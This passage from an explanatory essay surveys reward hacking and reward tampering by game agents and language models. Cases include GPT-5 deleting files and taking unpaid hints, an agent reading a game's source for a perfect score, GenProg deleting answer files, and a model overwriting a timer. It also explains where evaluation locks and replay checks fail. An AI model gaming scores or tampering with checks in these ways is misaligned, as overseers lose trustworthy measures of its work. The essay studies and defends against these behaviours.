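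| Another route | Saved states in Go-Explore and in Murphy's automatic player; memory values that researchers pass to an agent | GPT-5's deleted files and unpaid hints; reading hidden solutions; reading or editing an opponent's prompt; using a chess or Go engine; changing the position in *Pokémon Red* (only proposed); the interrupted save in *Pokémon Red* (by people) |

The upper left cell is play and the lower right is tampering. Play can include unwelcome results, such as the boat, a standard example of reward hacking. The upper right holds the disputed cases, which range from a lucky bounce in *Super Mario Bros.* that leaves the game running much as before to code execution that gives the player the same power over memory as an outside program.

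A record of the agent's outputs is usually enough to place a case in a row, but choosing the column requires judging what the rules permit, so some entries remain doubtful. The shared fall in Q\*bert is in the right column because the researchers came to blame a bug. If the agent was instead earning extra lives with its points, as they first thought, the case belongs in the left column with the boat.

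The tic-tac-toe crash could also go on the left, since the rules let a player choose any empty square. It is on the right because the win depended on exhausting the memory of the opponent's program, which is not part of the game of tic-tac-toe. The same kind of attack is ordinary play in Core War, a 1984 programming game studied in *Digital Red Queen* (2026). In Core War, programs called warriors fight inside the memory of a simulated computer. They scan for enemies, copy themselves and scatter instructions that stop any warrior that runs them. Disabling the opponent's program is the purpose of the game, so an attack on memory is not always tampering.

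Lehman and colleagues report a case outside games that would clearly belong in the lower right. GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software, scored programs by comparing their output with correct answers stored in text files. One evolved program deleted those files, and the scorer then gave perfect marks to it and all its competitors. When the tic-tac-toe player disabled its opponents, the scores still correctly recorded that they had forfeited, but once GenProg's answer files were gone, its scores no longer measured whether a program worked.

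With language models, it can be unclear even which row of the table a case belongs in. In the games that Kroiz and colleagues set up, a model asks for a paid hint by typing a command, so the command line is part of the controls. GPT-5 used the same command line to get hints from the hint program without paying. This belongs in the lower row because it bypassed the commands the game offered. Claude's proposal to correct its own notes on *Pokémon Red* does not fit in the table, because the notes were not part of the game.

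### How speedrunners divide up the same game

Speedrunners deal with such disagreements by keeping separate categories, each with its own rules and records. An "any%" run allows the player to reach the end by any means the rules do not ban. A "100%" run usually requires every collectible in the game, and a "glitchless" run restricts the use of bugs. Categories are constraints that runners choose. *What is a speedrun?*, a guide from the speedrunning website Speed Demos Archive, distinguishes chosen constraints from those built into the game, such as dying in a pit.

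When players of *Grand Theft Auto: Vice City* found a bug that let them redirect the program to the end credits, the any% record fell from about 53 minutes to 12. According to Hemmingsen, the community kept the records set with the bug and added a category without it. For *Yoshi's Island*, the site yoshi.science similarly lists a 100% category alongside the game's fastest category, in which players reach the credits through arbitrary code execution. Glitchless runs of *Super Mario Bros.* were moved from a separate leaderboard into the secondary categories, according to an announcement titled *Category Rearrangement*.

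Some categories make finer distinctions. TASVideos presents a tool-assisted run of *Super Mario World* by the player oddboo that is allowed to corrupt the game's memory freely. It may use arbitrary code execution to recover from a crash, but not to jump to the credits.

"Glitchless" is a loose term. According to the rules for *Ocarina of Time*, a glitch is hard to define, so the players vote on techniques and keep lists of what they allow and ban. Hemmingsen knows of no category that excludes all or even most glitches. In *The Elder Scrolls III: Morrowind*, a game with almost 450 quests, the record in the "No Major Glitches" category was under five minutes when he wrote.

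Ricksand objects that votes make the rules arbitrary, because the same run could set a record one year and be invalid the next. He proposes allowing a technique if it does not contradict what is true in the game's fictional world. Link may use a bomb to throw himself further, because explosions push people in his world, but he may not pass through a solid wall. Ricksand concedes that this gives no guidance for abstract games such as *Tetris* or tic-tac-toe. Fans could also justify a glitch by explaining it as magic.

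Speedrunners judge how a player produces an effect as well as the effect itself. In Hemmingsen's example, a player may use a technique to get through a wall, but typing a command that switches the wall off is cheating. Players also may not tilt the cartridge in the console to cause errors or watch the game's memory while they play. But Speed Demos Archive allows typed commands that correspond exactly to a setting in the game's menus. Typing such a command makes little difference, because the player could have made the same change in the menus.

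Whether loading a saved state counts as tampering depends on the category of run. ZeldaSpeedRuns' *Leaderboard Rules* let players save and reset within the game but forbid loading an emulator's saved states. TASVideos requires an emulator to have reliable saved states before people can use it for tool-assisted runs. It still does not let them edit the game directly. An older version of the site's rules bans tools that manipulate the game's program or memory. Go-Explore worked under much the same conditions, since it was allowed to reload earlier situations but not to make up new ones.

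For runs that must complete as much of a game as possible, TASVideos also forbids players from changing the completion statistics through glitches or memory corruption, and counts only "actual gameplay events". This closely resembles a ban on reward tampering, because the statistics must match what happened in the game. Runners can read this rule before they start, whereas the Q\*bert agent received only a reward based on the score.

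### When the instruction is only to win

A language model does receive instructions, but they often don't mention cheating. Kroiz and colleagues' prompt asked for a record score at tic-tac-toe, said that success required a win with a positive score, and didn't put any files off limits. A speedrunner might take this for an any% run. On this view, an agent that cheats after such a prompt has broken no instruction, and its behaviour shows only what it does when the instructions don't address cheating.

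Kroiz and colleagues list ambiguous instructions among the innocent explanations for behaviour that looks misaligned, meaning contrary to what people want from the model. Ambiguity affects whether the agent disobeyed anyone, but it does not move any case to another cell of the table, because deleting a game's files changes things that players may not change, regardless of the prompt.

One reply is that current models understand what people want without an explicit ban. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, has collected examples of models cheating on its tasks. An introduction to METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* on the forum LessWrong claims that these models are capable enough to know that the company did not want them to cheat. GPT-5 said its plan felt like cheating, which fits that claim, but it added that the instructions did not forbid the plan.

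Experiments with an explicit ban are a better test. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* and *CheatBench*, a ban reduced cheating at games but did not end it. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) found the same pattern outside games. They built eight settings in which a model could score well through unintended actions. In one, a sales agent can reach its quota only by recording invalid sales. In two others, the model has three attempts at a programming problem, but one of the tests expects a wrong answer, so code can pass every test only by deliberately producing that answer.

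The programming settings normally let the model give up with a special command, an honest option like the paid hint in tic-tac-toe. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues report that offering this option, or explicitly telling the model not to exploit particular features of the task, substantially reduced the unintended behaviour but did not eliminate it.

The results partly support both sides. If a ban stops much of the cheating, much of it probably depended on ambiguity about what was allowed. That ambiguity cannot explain all the cheating that remains after a clear ban, though some of the remaining cheating may be accidental.

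A model may also doubt that a ban is meant seriously. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* gave models a hint that they could follow to satisfy a grader. Some prompts told the model that this was a test of reward hacking, that following the hint would be misaligned, and that nobody wanted it to do so. The researchers call the results tricky to interpret because they could not assume that a model believed the statements in its prompt. The models considered nearly every plausible reading of their instructions, often repeatedly.

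## Why would an agent that maximises its score not respect that line?

The scorer gives the same reward for the same rise in score, whether or not the rules provide for the way the agent achieved it. The argument that an agent will therefore end up exploiting its game has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The scorer computes the agent's return from a recorded score.
2. Some action sequences available to the agent change that record without the play it should report.
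3. Some of these sequences yield a higher return than good play.
4. Training or planning finds them.
5. So the agent ends up using them.

The argument applies even if the agent does not know it is crossing a line. It covers both triggering a bug with a joystick and writing a score directly into memory. But each premise is true only of some agents and games.

### What the score records

The first premise is true by design for an Atari agent trained on score. It fits language models such as GPT-5 less well, because the points in their games appeared only in the prompt and were not used to train them. The argument applies to these models only if earlier training on other tasks taught them to pursue whatever counts as success.

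Designers use the score because it usually rises when a player does well. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, describes the general problem that such rewards often mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will help them get it. In *CoastRunners*, for example, hitting the targets was at best a means of doing well in the race.

The argument can fail at the start if the reward depends on more than the game's score. Skalse and colleagues point out that a reward function could in principle forbid every form of tampering if the state it reads includes the effects of the tampering. They therefore consider the distinction between tampering and other reward hacking somewhat imprecise.

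Whether an agent can change its recorded score without playing the game as intended depends on its harness and on the game. It could not do so in a game with no exploitable errors and no loops worth repeating, but it is hard to show that a game has neither.

### An exploit that usually fails

An exploit does not have to be reliable to yield more than good play. Suppose, with invented figures loosely modelled on the Q\*bert run, that honest play earns 10,000 points every time. An exploit earns 1,000,000 points in 8 runs out of 30 and 1,000 in the other 22. Its average is

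(8 × 1,000,000 + 22 × 1,000) / 30 = 267,400.

An agent that maximises its average score will choose the exploit, even though honest play would have scored higher in 22 of the 30 runs. The exploit would still have a higher average score than honest play if it worked only once in 110 runs.

An exploit can be selected even when scores are not averaged over episodes. The evolution strategy behind the Q\*bert result scored each of 798 offspring on a single episode and kept the best 50. If 188 of them tried the exploit in this example, about 50 would succeed and fill every place, so the offspring that played normally would contribute nothing to the next network.

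Other common ways of processing the reward can reverse the result. Suppose points normally come 25 at a time and the agent receives only the sign of each change in score. Honest play then earns a reward of 400. If the exploit adds its million points in a single jump, a successful run gains only 1 from it, and honest play is by far the better strategy. If the million also arrives 25 points at a time, a successful run earns about 40,000, and the exploit is again the better strategy.

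Delay also reduces the value of an exploit. With a discount factor of 0.99, a million points that arrive after 1,000 steps are worth only 43 at the start, since 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.000043. Honest play that earns 10 points on each of those steps is worth about 1,000. An agent trained with this discount factor would have no reason to prefer the exploit, even if it worked every time.

Some exploits do not earn a higher score than ordinary play. On the small boat-race grid, stepping back and forth earned the same reward as completing laps, and jumping to the credits of *Super Mario World* adds no points.

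### Does training find the exploit?

Only one of the three Q\*bert runs learned to use the blinking pyramid to much effect. A long, exact sequence of moves with no reward along the way is almost impossible to find by chance, so an agent can train for years without using an exploit that would earn it a high score. Skalse and colleagues note that reinforcement learning often settles on policies that do not maximise even the reward used in training.

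They also cite evidence that training finds exploits fairly often. Pan and colleagues wrote flawed rewards by hand for nine settings, and agents exploited them in five. In some experiments, reward and real performance rose together until performance suddenly collapsed while reward kept rising. In another case, an agent controlling Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, learned to cartwheel and did so much better than earlier agents that it broke the simulator.

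An agent that plans can find an exploit it has never carried out. Murphy's automatic player, for example, could discover a bug by simulating moves it had not yet played. The better an agent can predict the results of its actions, the less it depends on finding exploits by accident.

### Rocks, diamonds and a reward the agent can change

In their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues say an agent has an "instrumental goal" to tamper if it can tamper and doing so would increase its reward. The definition concerns what would increase the reward, so it applies even if the agent isn't capable enough to exploit the opportunity.

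Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering with the reward function, the program that computes the reward, from tampering with its inputs, the information the program receives. Changing an Atari scorer's coefficient from 1 to 1,000 would tamper with the function. Overwriting the score in the console's memory would tamper with the input, because the scorer would still work correctly but read a false number. They list the code-execution bug in Super Mario under tampering with the function, although it would affect only the input if the scorer were outside the game.

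Their main example is a grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designer wants diamonds there and no rocks. In one version, the reward at time t is

Rₜ = aₜ × (diamonds in the goal area) + bₜ × (rocks in the goal area),

where aₜ and bₜ are each either 1 or −1. Both parameters have a square on the grid, and a parameter changes sign when the agent steps on its square. Another square represents the user. Visiting the user sets a to 1 and b to −1, as the designer intended. The game begins with the wrong values, which reward rocks and penalise diamonds.

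An agent that maximises the reward it will receive sets both parameters to 1 and collects everything. With one diamond and one rock in the goal area, it then gets 2 at every step. Under the intended values it would get 1 − 1 = 0.

Everitt and colleagues examine a remedy that Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, proposed in 2007. Let Sₜ be the state at time t, and θₜ the pair of parameters in force at that time. At time k, the ordinary agent ranks its plans by the sum of R(Sₜ; θₜ) over future steps. The alternative agent ranks them by the sum of R(Sₜ; θₖ), so it judges the whole future by its current reward function. Changing the parameters later cannot increase this sum, because the later parameters do not appear in it. The agent therefore has no direct incentive to tamper with the reward function.

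But the agent will choose its later actions by whatever reward function is then in force. If it takes this into account, it has a reason to keep its present function, so that its later actions serve the same goal. On the grid, it goes on collecting rocks and avoids both the user and the parameter squares, so it neither rewrites its reward function nor gets corrected.

An agent that plans as if its present reward function will govern all its later choices has no reason to protect that function. It doesn't avoid the user or step on the parameter squares to change them, and it ends up collecting diamonds. Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning, a common reinforcement learning method, may naturally produce such agents. Their result assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's own actions. It would not hold if, for example, other agents could read the function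 and treated the agent differently because of it.

Neither way of planning removes the incentive to tamper with the inputs. In another version of the grid, the agent and the reward function see only four squares near the agent, and the reward counts the diamonds in the latest view of the goal area. The agent can visit a certain square to add a fake diamond to its view, like a picture taped to a camera lens. It gets the most reward by filling the view with fake diamonds and walking to the goal area.

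An agent that judges this plan by its current reward function still rates it highly, because that function doesn't change and counts any diamonds in view, real or not. Similarly, an Atari game's current scorer would rate highly a future in which the agent had overwritten the score.

Fake diamonds on this grid block the agent's own view, which gives it a reason to avoid them. Everitt and colleagues note that this reason disappears if the agent and the reward function receive different observations. This is the case in the usual Atari setup, where the agent sees the screen and the scorer reads memory, so a false score in memory would not hide anything the agent needs to play.

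Everitt and colleagues discuss a solution by Bill Hibbard, which bases the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world rather than directly on what it observes. An agent that remembers adding fake diamonds need not believe that the goal area contains real ones. This requires that the reward function can interpret the agent's beliefs and that those beliefs are accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* responds that an agent with an inaccurate model of the world would have simpler and more serious problems, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

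None of these designs would have changed what the boat in *CoastRunners* did, because the boat didn't tamper with the scorer or its inputs. Everitt and colleagues say their designs leave open how to specify a good reward.

### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes an extreme form of input tampering using a "delusion box", which is any mechanism that lets an agent rewrite what it observes before the observation reaches it. Since the reward is part of the observation, the agent can program the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step, whatever happens in the world.

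Ring and Orseau base their idealised agents on AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience and chooses the action with the highest expected value. No computer could run it. They also assume that the agent has explored enough to suspect that the box exists, so the agent does not have to find the exploit by luck.

Let P be the probability that the agent assigns to having a box, and r the average reward it expects if it has one but leaves it alone. Using the box is worth more than P × 1. Ignoring it is worth less than P × r + (1 − P) × 1, which generously assumes perfect reward if there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

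P > 1 / (2 − r).

If ordinary play brings an average reward of 0.5, the threshold is 1/1.5, or about 67 per cent. At 0.9 it is about 91 per cent. An agent that already plays well has less to gain, so it needs to be surer that the box is there. Once it is sure, it will stop playing honestly unless honest play already earns a perfect score.

Ring and Orseau compare this agent with three others. The first tries to reach a goal defined by its observations, and the second tries to predict its observations correctly. Both also use the box, the first to make itself observe success and the second to produce a sequence that is easy to predict. The third seeks knowledge and learns little from observations it has programmed itself, so an optimal version does not use the box consistently. A different aim can thus remove the incentive to use the box, though the knowledge-seeking agent would have no particular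 interest in winning a game either.

The box is a worst case, not a forecast about Atari agents. Ring and Orseau call most of their results "statements", support them with "arguments", and do not claim rigorous proofs. Their case still shows how far the incentive goes when an agent actually chooses its actions to maximise future reward and fully controls its inputs.

### A learned copy of *Doom*

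Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, measured something similar in an agent they had trained. They used a level of the shooting game *Doom* in which monsters on the far side of a room throw fireballs at the player. The agent moves to dodge the fireballs, and its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). The task counts as solved if the average score over 100 runs exceeds 750.

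Ha and Schmidhuber trained their agent in a copy of the level rather than the level itself. They first recorded 10,000 runs in which an agent moved at random. One neural network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers. Another learned to use those numbers and the agent's action to predict the next frame's 64 numbers and whether the agent would die. The second network could then run by itself as an imitation of the game.

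The controller, which chose the moves, had only 1,088 adjustable numbers. An evolution strategy adjusted them to make the agent survive as long as possible in the copy. The controller received the compressed frame and the copy's hidden state, the internal values that the predicting network carries from one step to the next. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player access to all of a game engine's memory.

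In early experiments, the agent learned to move in a way that, in some runs, kept the monsters in the copy of the game from firing any fireballs. When a fireball did begin to form, the agent could move so that it vanished. The real game has no such weakness. The copy predicted badly in situations that were rare in the recordings, and the agent had learned movements that led to those situations. It could read the copy's hidden state directly but could influence that state only by choosing moves.

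To make exploitation harder, Ha and Schmidhuber varied the copy's temperature, which controls how much randomness it adds to its predictions. They trained a controller at each temperature and tested it in the real game. The table gives average survival times and their spread.

| Temperature of the copy | Score in the copy | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
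| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random moves | – | 210 ± 108 |
| Best earlier entry on a public leaderboard | – | 820 ± 58 |

At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters in the copy never fire, so any policy would score nearly the maximum. The agent's score in that row, which looks like the most extreme exploit, comes from this failure of the copy, and the agent had learned nothing about dodging. At 0.50 the agent also did slightly worse in the real game than random moves, but Ha and Schmidhuber do not say how much of its score in the copy came from tricks and how much from another faulty copy.

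At a temperature of 1.15, the agent did better in the real game than in the copy. Ha and Schmidhuber attribute this to randomness making tricks harder to find. But randomness also makes the fireballs less predictable, which may simply have trained the agent to dodge better, and the two effects can't be separated using the table. At 1.30 the copy was so difficult that the average score fell again, although the results varied less. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), a later version of the work, repeats the best score of 1,092 and the advice about temperature.

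*AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the case as "Playing the Model, Not the Game". The case fits the argument from the premises well, because the copy serves as the game and survival in the copy as the recorded score. It also shows that the agent itself has to contribute very little. The controller only multiplied its inputs by fixed weights and added up the results, so it could hardly have had a concept of reward, let alone a plan to cheat.

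### Does training on reward produce a wish for reward?

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, rejects a stronger conclusion that people often draw from the argument, that an agent trained on reward will come to want reward and look for new ways to get it. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argues that reinforcement learning does not generally produce "reward optimizers", which he defines as agents that reliably prefer getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward.

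On his account, reward changes the network so that certain actions become more likely in certain situations. His example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. The robot becomes better at recognising trash and picking it up. Later it may learn that the button causes these changes, but that gives it no reason to press the button, because training has strengthened only its habits of dealing with trash.

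One answer is that training selects agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner replies that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies the reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours going to red objects as much as seeking reward. He adds that evolution selected for reproductive success but did not produce people whose main aim is to have as many descendants as possible.

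Turner does not accept mathematical guarantees as evidence either. Some learning algorithms provably find the policy with the highest return, but only under conditions such as trying every action in every situation often enough. A real agent that tried everything would soon destroy itself. He agrees that AIXI would seize control of its reward, but thinks this doesn't matter in practice because, as far as he knows, no real training method leads to an agent like AIXI. If he is right, we can learn little about trained agents from the delusion box.

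Turner's objection is about exploits that the agent has never tried, so it doesn't apply to the Q\*bert agent, which triggered the bug during training. He accepts that an agent which happens to press its reward button early in training may learn to press it again, and he advises keeping the button out of its reach at that stage.

### The replies to Turner

In the comments on the essay, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that once a system understands the world well, choosing the actions it expects to lead to reward will work better than trying to complete the task, so training should favour choosing actions for their reward. Steve Byrnes answered that reward and task completion may coincide early on, and that an agent that learns to care about the task during that period might then avoid the situations that would teach it to care about reward instead.

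Lukas Finnveden thought an agent could plausibly learn to care about the intended task instead of its reward if the two differ only in rare cases, such as when the agent can take control of its own reward. If they often differ slightly, training will keep favouring an agent that follows the reward. This happens in many games. In *CoastRunners*, the score and progress in the race could diverge at any target along the route, so an agent would have had little chance to learn to care about racing before it learned to pursue the score.

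A discussion thread, *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, offers a counterexample. An agent repeatedly chooses between two levers, only one of which gives a reward. A simple network learns to pull the left one. If training stops and the levers are then switched, it keeps pulling left forever. A network with a memory, trained by the same method but shown its past rewards, pulls the wrong lever perhaps five times after a switch and then changes over, with no further training. The training method has no model of the environment, but it produced a network that follows the reward.

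This shows that a method of the kind Turner discusses can produce an agent that responds to reward in a form it has never received. It doesn't quite show that the agent is a reward optimizer in his sense, because the whole task is to pull the lever that gives reward, so the agent never has to choose between the reward and something else.

Other systems pursue a high value directly. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, looks ahead from each position and prefers moves with a high estimated chance of winning. Murphy's automatic player did much the same with its own objective. Another contributor to the thread counts AlphaZero's approach as optimising for reward. Turner added a note in 2023 limiting his essay to methods that adjust a policy directly from reward without a model of the environment, so neither program contradicts it. One person replied that this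 limit makes the essay irrelevant to the capable planning systems people worry about most.

Turner returned to the subject in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, where he argues that recent language models find unintended solutions to tasks, such as writing the expected test results into their code, but do not pursue the reward signal for its own sake. He cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude gradually towards changing its own reward function. Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials.

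He also withdraws part of his 2022 case, which assumed that an agent would learn about reward too late in training for it to become a central aim. Language models read about reward before their reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen an interest in it from the start. He now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did then, though he still does not expect it to arise spontaneously.

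The distinction is sometimes hard to apply. One commenter mentions a model that was supposed to make a function run faster but instead overwrote the timer so that it returned zero. Another commenter treats the timer as an input to the reward function rather than part of it. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, the model tampered with an input, even if it did so only to look successful at the task.

### Habits, plans and points in a prompt

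Turner's account explains the trained game agents better. The Q\*bert agent, the boat and the agent in the treasure room of *Montezuma's Revenge* all repeated behaviour that had earned reward during training. His account also helps explain why, when Ha and Schmidhuber moved their controllers into the real game, the ones trained at low temperatures kept moving as they had in the copy, although this now got them killed. An agent that understood the real game and was trying to maximise its score would have started to dodge.

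The view that agents pursue reward fits systems that search through possible futures. Murphy's program compared the available futures by its objective and paused *Tetris* because that option scored highest, so it needed no habit of pausing. Changing the objective would have changed its next decision, whereas a trained policy needs further training to behave differently.

Language models fall between the two. The models that Kroiz and colleagues tested responded to the points deducted for a hint without any retraining, much as the network with a memory switched levers. But the points in the prompt were not the reward used to train the models, so even maximising those points would not show that a model was pursuing reward in Turner's sense.

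## How can a game environment prevent or reveal such exploits?

Restricting an agent to the game's controls stops most tampering from outside the game, such as deleting its files, but it would not have stopped the boat in *CoastRunners* or the Q\*bert agent, which used only the controls. Developers can address those exploits by making the controls slightly unreliable, checking how the agent got its score, or changing the reward.

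### Keeping the agent away from the scorer

In a locked environment, the harness sends the agent's button presses to the game but offers no tool for writing to memory. The developer of the *Pokémon Red* harness ended Claude's proposals this way. The scorer runs as a separate process and reads a copy of the game that the agent cannot access.

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), an audit of tests for AI agents, includes a checklist for keeping an agent separate from its scoring. Under the checklist, developers should run the scoring code outside the agent's container, the closed-off part of the computer in which it works. They should also keep reference answers out of the agent's file system, copy its work out before inspecting it, and never run text from the agent as code. A scorer that ran such text would have the same weakness as *Super Mario World*, where players can supply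 data that the processor runs as code.

Telling an agent to stay away from a game's files is not enough. *Kepler* (Wu, 2026) describes a harness for ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the agent must work out. The instructions required the agent to act on the game only through the tools provided, but it could still read other files on the computer. One agent read all 2,172 lines of a game's program and got a perfect score of 100. A clean rerun scored 46.91. By then, Wu had cited the perfect run as evidence that the harness worked. In response, Wu moved the game files out of the agents' folders, which made accidental discovery less likely, but the agents could still read the files.

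A second failure spoiled Wu's test of how much the harness's special tools contributed. He meant to run six agents without the tools, but the tools were still on the disk, and all six agents found and used them. Wu therefore withdrew his conclusions.

*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) reports similar leaks with the same set of games. Early harnesses let an agent learn a game's real name, search the web, or start a second copy of the game for unscored practice. The researchers moved the agent into an isolated container, removed the name from everything it could see, and made the server reject a second copy. They call these measures engineering controls, not a security proof. A model could still recognise the look of a game it knew from training.

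### Why partial locks fall short

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) measured what happens when only part of an environment is locked. Its tasks come from machine learning rather than games. An agent edits a program that learns to predict credit risk, classify images or judge the sentiment of sentences, and is graded by the program's test score.

The agent can cheat by changing the program that computes the score or by reading the test data during training. The equivalents in a game would be rewriting the scorer and reading a hidden solution. Atinafu and Cohen ran a scripted attack that tried both methods, with 120 episodes for each combination of lock and language model. The results were the same for both models.

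| What is locked | Success in changing the score | Success in reading test data |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% |
| Score computation | 0% | 100% |
| Test data | 100% | 0% |
| Both | 0% | 0% |

Each lock stopped one attack and had no effect on the other. The attacks were scripted, so the table shows which attacks each lock allows but not whether an agent would choose to try them.

Atinafu and Cohen also ran agents without a script and asked them only to improve the score. These agents tried to change the evaluation program in half of all episodes and never tried to read the test data. Locking the score computation would have been enough to stop them, but another agent might have read the test data instead.

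The figure of one half is hard to interpret because Atinafu and Cohen used two agent designs equally often, and the same figure would also result if one design always edited the evaluation program and the other never did. They tested only two fairly small language models and counted any edit to the evaluation program as an attempt.

The unscripted agents' episodes took about 25 to 31 per cent longer with the score computation locked. The full lock added only about 2 per cent when the agent changed nothing. Even with the full lock, the software that logs and blocks file access can miss a read by another program that the agent starts. The study leaves out attacks on the operating system.

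Even when an agent is completely separated from the system that scores it, it can still exploit bugs through its permitted interface. *ArchEval v0.5* (2026), a test in which agents design computer hardware, keeps the simulator that computes the official score out of their reach. The agents therefore can't edit the simulator, but they can still take other shortcuts, so the researchers check the logs for these. In a video game, the permitted interface is the controller, and all the bug exploits in Q\*bert and *Super Mario World* remain possible.

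### Making the controls unreliable

Many bug exploits depend on exact timing. The original Arcade Learning Environment was fully deterministic, so the same inputs always led to the same result. An agent could therefore do well by memorising a sequence of joystick movements and ignoring the screen.

Machado and colleagues introduced "sticky actions" to prevent this. On every frame, the environment carries out the agent's new action with a probability of 0.75 and otherwise repeats the action from the previous frame. If the agent keeps each choice for four frames, the chance that the new action never takes effect is 0.25⁴, or about 0.4 per cent, but the agent cannot know on which frame it will start.

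Suppose an exploit needs ten different inputs on ten consecutive frames. The chance that all ten arrive on time is

0.75¹⁰ = 0.056,

or about 6 per cent. With 100 such inputs it is about 1 in 3 trillion. Inputs that are the same as the one before don't count, because repeating the previous action then changes nothing.

Machado and colleagues tested sticky actions on an algorithm they call the Brute. It records every sequence it has tried, follows the best one so far, and occasionally makes a random move to look for a better sequence. They compared it with DQN, a reinforcement learning method that chooses actions based on the screen image.

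| Game | Brute, original | Brute, sticky | DQN, original | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Asterix* | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| *Seaquest* | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| *Space Invaders* | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute's scores fell sharply, while DQN's hardly changed. The experiment compares memorised play with play that reacts to the screen, so it does not measure how many bug exploits would still work.

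An exploit that reacts to the screen can survive for the same reason DQN did. The boat in *CoastRunners* could correct its steering after a late turn and keep circling. In Q\*bert, the first trick requires the agent to wait until Coily is next to it before jumping. If the agent jumps a frame late, it may only have to wait for another chance.

Even a 6 per cent chance of success can make an exploit worth trying. In the earlier example with invented scores, the exploit was worth more than honest play if it worked once in 110 runs, and 6 per cent is about once in 18. If the agent can repeat a failed attempt without losing anything, it has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding within 40 tries.

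A random starting position is a weaker measure, because the game remains deterministic after the start. Machado and colleagues warned in 2017 that an agent could still exploit bugs with a perfectly timed sequence of actions, and gave Q\*bert as an example. Months later, the blinking pyramid exploit in that game became known. The agent that found it started each episode after a random wait, but the exploit still worked in some of its test runs.

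Sticky actions make no difference to an agent that deletes files from a command line, because its commands do not pass through the controller.

### Replaying the inputs

A replay check enters the inputs recorded during a run into a fresh copy of the game and compares the two scores. *GameAnything* (2026), a test in which agents modify games, similarly repeats the agent's submitted actions in a clean copy of the game and records what happens. A second agent then explores the modified game independently, since the first agent's demonstration might avoid the parts that do not work.

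Replay works well for exposing state editing. If an agent plays until its score is 1,200 and then writes 9,999 into memory, replaying its recorded inputs in a fresh copy of the game produces a score of 1,200. This check requires a log that the agent cannot alter. Wu's rules forbade agents to edit the log, but nothing in the file system enforced this.

Replaying an agent's inputs on a fresh copy of the game won't reveal bug exploits, because the copy has the same bugs. For example, replaying the Q\*bert agent's joystick movements would make the pyramid blink again and produce the same score.

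Replay also fails to detect an agent whose only exploit was obtaining forbidden information. The agent that read the game's program made legal moves afterwards, so replaying them would have produced the same perfect score. Wu writes that the agent's record looked better than honest play, with fewer actions and no wrong predictions. The rerun gave a different result because it was a new attempt rather than a replay of the old moves.

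A mismatch between an agent's local score and its replayed score does not always mean the agent cheated. One set of Wu's runs scored 100.00 on his own computer but 94.42 when the official server replayed it. Two of the recordings contained a click outside the game's grid, which the local version accepted and the server rejected.

Randomness makes replay harder. With sticky actions, the log has to contain the actions that reached the game, not just those the agent chose. If the game itself has random events, the fresh copy has to reproduce those too.

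### Flags and human observers

Designers can plant exploits and have software flag their use automatically, as in Hack-Verifiable TextArena. The software detects only the exploits the designers defined, so it does not flag an agent that exploits an unplanned bug.

Watching every run would reveal some exploits, but it is rarely practical. A person would see within a minute that the boat in the boat race wasn't racing, and the blinking pyramid is nearly as obvious. In the Q\*bert study, however, the episodes in a single round of training could add up to 370 hours of play. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* makes the same objection to human inspection and adds that language models used as judges can be unreliable and expensive.

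Some exploits also look like skilled play. A video of the agent that read the game's program would have shown it solving a puzzle quickly. An observer would have needed the list of files the agent opened to notice the problem.

### Rewarding something other than the score

After the *CoastRunners* experiment, OpenAI suggested three ways to avoid a badly chosen reward. An agent could imitate human demonstrations, and would then try to finish the race because most people do. People could also judge the agent's episodes or share control with it, and OpenAI thought that a very small amount of feedback might have stopped the circling. Or the agent could train on many similar games and infer that the goal of a racing game is usually to finish.

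These were only proposed research directions. OpenAI itself pointed out that an agent might draw the wrong lesson from other games. If driving off the road carried only a small penalty in all of them, the agent might treat it as harmless in a new game where much more was at stake. An agent that learns from demonstrations also picks up the demonstrators' habits, so one that imitated speedrunners would learn to exploit the same bugs.

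Human feedback replaces the score with a person's judgement, which helps when an agent steers a boat in circles to collect points. But an agent that can tamper with the feedback before it arrives may do that instead of earning a good rating.

### A reward made of movable blocks

Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) built REALab, a simulated three-dimensional world where agents collect apples and can tamper with their own reward. Ordinary training environments send the reward through a channel that the agent cannot affect, but REALab stores it as the distance between two blocks that the agent can push or carry.

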